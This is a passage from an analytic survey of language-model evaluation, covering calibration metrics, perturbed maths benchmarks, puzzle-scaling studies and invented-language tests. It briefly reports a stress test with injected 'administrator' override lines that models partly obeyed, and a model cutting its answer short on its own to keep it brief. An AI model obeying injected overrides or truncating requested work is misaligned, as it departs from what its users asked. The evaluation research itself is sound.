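A change in ranking after distribution alignment doesn't prove that the raw ranking was wrong. Two models are both perfectly calibrated if one is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence and the other is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence. If distribution alignment lowers the first model's accuracy to 60%, its 80% confidence looks 20 points too high. The method assumes that a less accurate version of the model would keep the same confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones, but a well-calibrated model would lower its confidence. Raw ECE is still the relevant figure for a user deciding whether to believe a model's stated 80%, while ACE is for researchers who want to know whether a larger model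 judges its answers better or is simply right more often.

### Penalising confident mistakes

The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers use one required confidence at a time. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average over every possible requirement instead. The points are the same: an error costs t/(1 − t) for a user who requires confidence t. That user accepts an answer if its stated confidence s is at least t. Averaged evenly over all values of t from 0 to 1, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is

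s for a right answer, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one,

where ln is the natural logarithm. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s) on average. The slope of this expression is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s = p, so BAS is also a proper scoring rule. Higher is better, and a model that never answers scores zero.

Under BAS, a right answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.90 and a wrong one scores −1.40. At 60% confidence, the scores are 0.60 and −0.32. The example model has a BAS of 0.22, and the model that always gives 65% confidence has a BAS of 0.28. If the example model gave 100% confidence instead of 90%, its Brier score would worsen only from 0.245 to 0.27, but its BAS would fall from 0.22 to −0.76.

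That last figure depends on an arbitrary cap on confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer at 100% is infinite, so Wu and colleagues treat 100% as 99.99%. If they had used 99.9999%, the model would have scored −1.46. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) also notes that one wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate the score. This matters in practice because some models often report 100% confidence. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 68% of questions.

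Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on factual, medical and mathematical questions. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral) because it gave more of its wrong answers at close to 100% confidence. ECE and AURC don't show this difference, which matters to anyone who acts only on near-certain answers.

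The researchers then corrected Llama's confidences using 1,000 other questions with known answers. Its ECE fell to 0.015, which looks excellent, but its BAS rose only to 0.02. Llama got about 19% of the questions right, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of 19% would also have a BAS of 0.02. The correction removed the overconfidence, but the corrected confidences gave almost no information about which answers to trust.

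The Brier score can be derived from the same model of decisions as BAS, although Wu and colleagues present BAS as the only common measure that comes from such a model. BAS averages over all confidence requirements equally. If the average instead gives a requirement of t a weight of 2(1 − t), the result is accuracy minus the Brier score. Compared with the Brier score, BAS gives more weight to users who demand high confidence.

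BAS also resembles log loss, a proper scoring rule that takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Wu and colleagues found that the two were highly correlated across their tests, but they differ for underconfident models. Suppose a model gets one of two questions right. Its log loss is the same whether it states 99.9% confidence both times or 0.1% both times, but its BAS is −2.45 at 99.9% and almost exactly zero at 0.1%. The second score is near zero because almost no user would accept an answer given at 0.1% confidence, so the model's wrong answer does no harm.

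### Whether the confidences fit together

All these measures compare confidence with the answer key. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, also compare a model's confidences with one another. They too show that calibration isn't enough by using a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. They also point out that good calibration across a benchmark can hide large errors within one subject.

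The C1 tests include several rules from probability theory. A model's confidences in rival answers to one question should add up to 100%. Its confidence in a two-step answer should equal its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second, given that the first is correct. Rewording a question shouldn't change the model's confidence in its answer.

Another rule is that confidence should be at least as high on a logically easier version of a question as on the original. For example, an easier version of "Which river runs through the town where this novelist was born?" names the town and asks only for the river. Anyone who can answer the original question should be able to answer the easier one.

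The main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and two-step questions from the MuSiQue benchmark. The model answered each question 16 times, a language model grouped answers with the same meaning, and confidence was measured as the share of answers in the largest group. On 31% of the questions, confidence was lower on the easier version. In smaller trials, five other models showed the same pattern on 14% to 40% of questions, with standard errors of roughly seven to nine percentage points.

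When the researchers asked the Qwen model to state its confidence, it broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, mostly because its answers were so often nearly 100% that there was little room for one confidence to exceed another. For the same reason, it failed the test of rival answers, where its stated confidences added up to roughly 600% on average.

The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, because 16 attempts give only a rough estimate and any drop counts as a violation. If a model's true shares were in the right order, at 70% on the full question and 80% on the easier one, 16 attempts at each would still reverse them about one time in five. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise isn't the cause, because violations grew when they used more attempts, but the result they report for this is on reworded questions, not easier ones. They also acknowledge that the spread of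 a model's answers may not reflect what it believes.

A perfectly coherent model could fail this test as well. Suppose it is almost certain that the novelist was born in Paris, but is wrong. It will then be almost certain that the answer to the full question is the Seine. If it is given the correct birthplace, a small town about which it has little information, it should become less sure of the river. Supplying the birthplace therefore doesn't necessarily make the question easier for a model that is confidently mistaken about it. The multiplication test has the same weakness, since it also supplies the correct first answer. Testers could largely avoid the problem by using only questions whose first step the model answers correctly.

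Matta and colleagues conclude that calibration and coherence are separate properties. A model can be calibrated without being coherent, as the constant model is, but the two properties can still improve together. When they told Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.21 and its average departure from the multiplication rule fell from 0.24 to 0.14.

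## Experiments that alter familiar questions

A perturbation test changes a question in a controlled way and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. For example, the original question might be "Mina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils, then gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many does she have left?" The correct answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19.

The answer should still be 19 if we rename Mina to Tomas, turn the pencils into marbles, or add that the boxes are blue. Other changes should alter it. With 7 pencils in each box the answer is 23, and if her brother gives Mina 5 pencils instead, it is 29. If we leave out how many pencils a box holds, the right response is that the answer can't be determined.

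A tester needs both changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not. A program that always replies "19" gets every version right if only the names change, but fails when the numbers do. A model that handles new numbers correctly may still wrongly subtract 2 when the question mentions that two of the boxes are dented.

Each altered question is compared with its own original, so the tester doesn't need to know how hard the original was, only that the change didn't affect the difficulty. That isn't easy to establish. For example, a problem about 47 boxes of 86 pencils calls for the same reasoning as Mina's, but the multiplication is easier to get wrong.

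### New questions for an old test

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school maths problems, and by 2024 contamination was a serious worry. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI replaced the questions. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k.

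Most of the work went into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. A second person solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones.

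The results are historical, since the models date from mid-2024 or earlier. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions in GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests memorisation.

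But memorisation explained only part of the scores. The accuracy of Phi-2, a small model, fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns the general method even when it has also seen the answers.

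### Old questions with new details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. Another variant, GSM-NoOp, added a sentence that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

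In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The study covered 25 models, most of them small. These four show the range:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
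|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in a problem lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. On GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem, most models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without that sentence, although a few weaker models improved a great deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models reproduce steps they have seen in training instead of genuinely reasoning.

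### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that a score on 100 questions is a rough measurement. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, so its lower score of 82.1% on the new versions could be due to chance. By their test, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse and one did significantly better.

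Two of those four results are doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues list exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score and spread for Gemma 7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B as for their respective chat versions, although the scores on the original questions differ. This looks like a copying error.

Phi-3.5-mini's score varied by about 15 points across the 50 sets of new questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues also found striking. But the reported standard deviation of 3.4 points is slightly below the 3.8 points that chance alone would produce for a model with an 82% probability of getting each question right.

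The new numbers were also larger. The original question behind the paper's example template has a total of 62 toys, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce that question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that for this template the larger numbers alone would cut Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%, which is most of the drop the model showed on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated drop from the same change is less than one percentage point.

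Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using an analysis that allowed for 50 versions of one problem tending to be easy or hard together. Eight models showed a significant change, but four of those changes were no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. The remaining failures had no common cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, so arithmetic was probably the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

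The other models may still have gotten worse, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of three or four points would usually go undetected. When Ivanova and colleagues compared seven largely unrelated models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that anyone who really understands the problem about Mina will always solve it when it is about Tomas too, so there is no random variation to allow for. The critics reply that people also slip, since a pupil who knows the method can still miscopy a number or forget to carry. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree, but think such slips are very rare on simple problems, especially with pen and paper. Neither side measured how often people slip on these questions.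 The argument from understanding also works better for changes of name than for changes of number, because a new number can make the sums harder.

The drop on GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant sentences to the problems, was significant for every model, but some of the questions may be ambiguous. A pupil may reasonably suppose that a maths problem mentions five small kiwis for a reason, perhaps because Oliver throws them away. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found that the drop almost disappeared for GPT-4o and two newer Claude models when ambiguous sentences were removed. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders can't check how many were ambiguous.

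### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, rather than just the names and numbers. They took 11 tasks that models did well and wrote a "counterfactual" version of each, which needs the same procedure but has different answers. Examples include a programming language that counts list items from one instead of zero, a guitar with altered tuning, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

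The clearest case is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so that "10" means nine. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 48 = 83. In base 9, 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the last digit is 4, 1 carries over, and the answer is 84. Someone who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation, but someone who has only memorised sums will say 83.

A model might also say 83 because it missed the instruction. To check for this, the researchers asked an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). If a model gets this right and the addition wrong, it has probably understood the rule but can't use it to add.

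The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, all long out of date. They did consistently worse under the unfamiliar rules, and in arithmetic the accuracy of some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than closeness to 10. Up to 16 worked examples narrowed GPT-4's gap in two-digit addition but didn't close it.

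Still, most counterfactual scores were better than chance, and models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the unusual one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reasoned and recited. They also acknowledge that the versions may differ in difficulty. Sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit. A musician who has to name a note of a tune in a new key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step.

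People would also make mistakes on these tasks, for example when adding a column of figures in base 9 under time pressure. Wu and colleagues expect that people would find the right answers given enough time, but they didn't test this.

### Increasing the pressure in steps

These older studies mostly altered a question in one way, by one amount. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at five levels each. A language model wrote the altered versions, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 tests. Six of the seven types of change should not change the answer. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so a model should decline to give a number.

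Golsefid's "collapse point" is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered questions. That threshold is about 78% for o4-mini, which got 98% of the unaltered questions right, and about 58% for Phi-4-mini, which got 72% right.

| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | none | none | none | none |
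| Misspellings and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Different layout | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding with related detail | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| No possible answer | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled every change of wording, layout and context. GPT-4o mini's performance broke down at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. GSM-NoOp was meant to expose this weakness, which only some models still had by 2025.

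All four failed on conflicting instructions, which range from a mild suggestion to a line presented as an administrator's that overrides the task. Ignoring such a line may not always be right. A model that obeys it may be following instructions too readily, but its arithmetic could still be fine.

For unanswerable questions, the levels are different kinds of problem rather than degrees of the same one. The models noticed missing information 92% to 95% of the time and invented evidence 78% to 90% of the time. They did much worse on impossible premises, such as Mina giving away 30 pencils when she has only 24. The three commercial models flagged the impossibility 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic anyway. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at maths, flagged it 47% of the time.

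The instructions asked for a final number, which may have discouraged models from objecting, although they still objected when information was missing. GPT-4o mini also marked the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and Golsefid didn't compare its marks with a person's. None of the four models was a leading one by the time the study appeared in August 2026.

### Humanity's First Exam

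Google DeepMind has applied the same idea to the best current models, using questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 prompts that was released on 24 November. Some prompts are text only and others include pictures. One task is to look at several coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models work without tools and answer in a single turn, so the results don't depend on a harness.

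The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, or seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model answers each prompt several times, so the exam can measure consistency both between attempts and between variations.

Pass@k needs only one success in k attempts, while pass^k needs k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

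pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A model that is right 97% of the time has an almost 100% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right (pass@4), but only a 0.97⁴, or about 89%, chance of getting all four right (pass^4). Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who can check the answers and try again, and pass^k for someone who runs the model unattended.

Family pass^k is even stricter. The model must answer all four prompts in the family correctly on all k attempts, so for k = 4, all 16 answers must be correct.

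Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading companies, including smaller and faster ones. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, as Faisal reports, and the lowest published score was 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of four or five points, so small differences between the top scores are not reliable evidence that one model is better than another.

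If every attempt were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 out of 16 in only 61% of families. The top five did far better because their failures cluster. A model that miscounts the mugs once is likely to miscount them again and to struggle with a similar picture, but on most other prompts it never fails.

This clustering makes family pass^4 harder to interpret. Suppose a model always fails the same 16 prompts and always gets the other 528 right. Its accuracy is 97%. Its family pass^4 is 88% if the 16 prompts are in 16 different families, and 97% if they fill four whole families. Although this model is perfectly consistent across attempts, its score could resemble that of a model that makes occasional slips. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 on the same prompt distinguishes consistent failure from occasional slips, because a model that gets a prompt right on only some attempts can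 do it, but not reliably.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the mistake. The exam is therefore stronger evidence of unreliable vision than of unreliable reasoning.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the scoring. The designers kept a seed only if at least one of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and relatable, and that a failure would be shocking.

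The exam is thus a collection of easy questions that models are known to get wrong, so its scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Suppose one easy question in 20 trips up a panel model, and a new model makes mistakes only on those questions. If it gets 3% of the selected questions wrong, its error rate on all easy questions is 0.15%.

Some seed questions were probably selected because a model failed them by chance. Five models with four attempts each make 20 attempts, so a question that each model fails 1% of the time still has an 18% chance of selection. Such questions will look easier when another model is tested on them.

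The panel's makeup may also affect the ranking. Four of its five models came from Google and Anthropic, and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the selection disadvantaged Google's and Anthropic's newer models relative to OpenAI's, which may partly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's lead. A panel with equal numbers from each company would have been fairer.

About 80% of the prompts remain private, which should slow contamination. Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The contest is a good way to find faults, but its tasks will be even less typical of everyday questions.

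## Experiments that control difficulty or training data

When testers alter an existing question, the results still depend on how hard the original was and whether it was in the model's training data. Some researchers instead invent the whole task so that they can increase its difficulty in measured steps. Others also train the model themselves, so they know exactly what its training data contains.

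### Puzzles of adjustable size

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution much longer without changing the rules.

Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, the other n − 1 disks must all be on the middle peg. Getting them there is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. The largest disk then moves once, and the others have to move again to end up on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves,

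M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take M(n) = 2^n − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models. The team, at Apple, shares members with the GSM-Symbolic team. They distrusted maths benchmarks because models had scored lower on the 2025 papers of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 papers, while people had scored higher on the 2025 papers. One possible reason is that the 2024 questions had leaked into training data.

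In checker jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap ends of a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In river crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

The reasoning models, all now long out of date, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and o3-mini at two settings. The ordinary models were Claude without written reasoning and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero or close to it.

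In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse came at about eight disks, or 255 moves. In checker jumping it came at four pieces of each colour (24 moves), and in river crossing at three pairs (11 moves). Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web and that models had therefore seen few of them.

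Two other results were more surprising. Near the collapse point, models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an algorithm for solving the puzzles hardly helped.

### Objections and rejoinders

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that some of the river crossings had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under these rules. The original study had counted those cases as failures. In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues use only crossings with fewer than six pairs. They add that the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

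Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. With a boat for four, it reliably solved cases with as many as 100 pairs. The 100-pair case can be solved in 197 trips by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one returns, so nobody is separated from their agent. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

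Lawsen also argued that the models were hitting limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The collapse came at far fewer disks, so Lawsen suggested that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that stopped to save space would leave its list unfinished rather than make an illegal move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether answer length explains the failures by asking for only a few moves at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. But their method adds a difficulty, because each request starts mid-game and the model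 has to work out the plan again. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks and often got stuck in loops.

Lawsen's last objection was that the models could produce the correct method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were nearly always right when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks (32,767 moves), although Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues respond that well-known programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test unaided calculation, but someone who only wants the puzzle solved would prefer the program.

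The finding about supplied algorithms is also weaker than it looks. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, but the one for checker jumping is a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so its failure on checker jumping shows little about whether it can follow fixed steps.

### Collapse or accumulated slips

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was again high on small versions and dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, past a threshold that differed between puzzles. Writing more reasoning didn't reliably help. Stronger models have appeared since, and their thresholds may be much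 higher.

Utsho and colleagues expect a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and they take a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching. But their own paper contains a formula that undermines this test. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole tower with probability

p^(2^n − 1).

With p at 99.5%, the chance of a fully correct solution is 86% for five disks, 53% for seven, 28% for eight and under 1% for ten. A model with the same small error rate on every move would appear to collapse, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right. In this study, any formatting mistake also fails the attempt, and a longer answer gives the model more opportunities to make one.

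A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however, because it implies that the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. They also had DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token, to see whether random sampling caused the errors. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so sampling is an unlikely cause, but the model may still have made mistakes in its calculations.

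Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a source for such mistakes. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token matters. They suppose that it is slightly inaccurate and that its errors build up over a long task. The output stays correct until the total error passes a threshold, because the model has to pick one token and a small error still leaves the right one closest. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions an error can take. When there are two directions, it reduces to

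accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the number of steps. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and they gave the model a simple rule for choosing the disk. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1, whose position from the right gives the disk's rank by size, starting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve as the number of moves grew.

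Other causes could produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't prove the explanation. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again when the prompt dictated a method, which suggests that Pro had been switching between methods. The best evidence comes from multiplication, where labelling each digit with its place helped, as it should if the trouble is attention to the wrong digits. With these labels, Flash did better than the stronger Pro did without them.

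The drop in accuracy is real, but it doesn't show that reasoning has broken down. Testers can tell whether a model chose a bad move or lost track of the disks by giving it the strategy and a position from the middle of the game, as *LEAD* (2026) does.

### Small models with known training data

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model knows how many Hanoi solutions its training data contained. Zhao, Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training their own models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data contained only strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Given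 a string and two operations to perform in order, the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

| Operations in the test | Intermediate step and answer both right |
|---|---|
| Same combination as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar operation and one new | 0% |
| Only the new operation | 0% |

Sometimes only the model's intermediate step or only its final answer was correct. The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. When the researchers trained a model on one order and tested it on the other, it still used the order it had learned, so its answer was always correct but its intermediate step was always wrong. In another test, the intermediate step was always correct but the answer almost never was.

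Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained only on one-step problems couldn't solve two-step ones. Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question, and accuracy fell as they changed more of it. They conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data.

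Any learner would fail some of these tests. A model that has never seen the second operation and knows no English cannot work out what that operation's symbol means, so the zeros in the last two rows are not evidence about reasoning. Deleting a letter from the string also removes information the model needs, so it changes more than the format. Changes to less important parts of the question did less harm.

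The 0.01% for new combinations is more informative, because the model had been trained on both operations. But two operations make only four possible pairs, and the training data covered three, so a model could learn each pair as a separate task without learning the individual operations. Large models are trained on millions of instructions that share words and steps, which favours learning the parts far more strongly.

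Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With high probability, a model's average test error is at most its training error, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 to 1. A model may do much better than this limit. Four-letter and five-letter strings don't overlap at all, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which no model could exceed because its error is never more than B.

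Further training in which about 0.015% of the examples were of the new kind also quickly fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that models depend on familiar patterns. The result fits equally well with a model that mainly needed to learn what an instruction meant.

To check whether the results carry over to larger models, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B further on the same letter puzzles and saw similar trends. This evidence is useful but limited, because the larger models had just practised one narrow format and the trends may reflect that practice. A better test would describe the operations in plain English to a model that hadn't had this training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles leave out much of the ambiguity and variety of ordinary language.

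### Invented languages

Invented languages allow this kind of test on a model trained on ordinary text. The rules are new, and the prompt explains them in English. An artificial language may already be familiar to the model, since books about Volapük, for example, date back to the 1880s. *ConlangBench* (2026), a benchmark of constructed languages, tests both what models know about them and what they can learn.

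In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) made up their own rules to challenge the claim that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, are enough to explain everything a language model does. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without written reasoning, OLMo, and a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, none of which is a leading model today. Each model answered each kind of prompt 50 times and saw no examples of correct output.

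One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but listed the rare pairs. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories.

| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, with pairs listed | Story in the new language |
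|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Listing the pairs in the prompt had a small effect, while telling the models to use them had a very large one. These figures depend partly on how the team cleaned the outputs. Before cleaning, Qwen's share in the new language was only 7.6% when it was told to use the pairs, still well above the 3.0% when the prompt only listed them. Llama's results for those two prompts weren't reliably different.

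In the second group, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with "-qw", as in "the cat slept boilqw by the fire". When they were also instructed to make the extra verb unrelated and random-feeling, all the models used verbs less similar in meaning to the main one. They varied in how reliably they included the marker.

The translation tasks were the hardest. One combined about 15 rules. In it, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, and two other endings also changed meaning, so copying the endings would give the wrong tense. Another task combined about 17 rules, and its answers used only digits and punctuation that did not appear in the prompt.

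On the first translation task, all the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but a model could do that by copying endings from the prompt. Copying doesn't help on the second task, where the models' scores diverged. On a scale where 1 means that the answer has the same short runs of characters as the key, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had zero. Qwen occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

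Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on the meaning of an instruction. Qwen's exact matches are good evidence for this, since word associations alone are unlikely to produce them. But the claim the paper refutes is extreme, so a single convincing success is enough to refute it, however often the model fails. Zimmerman and colleagues also say that they haven't shown human-like understanding.

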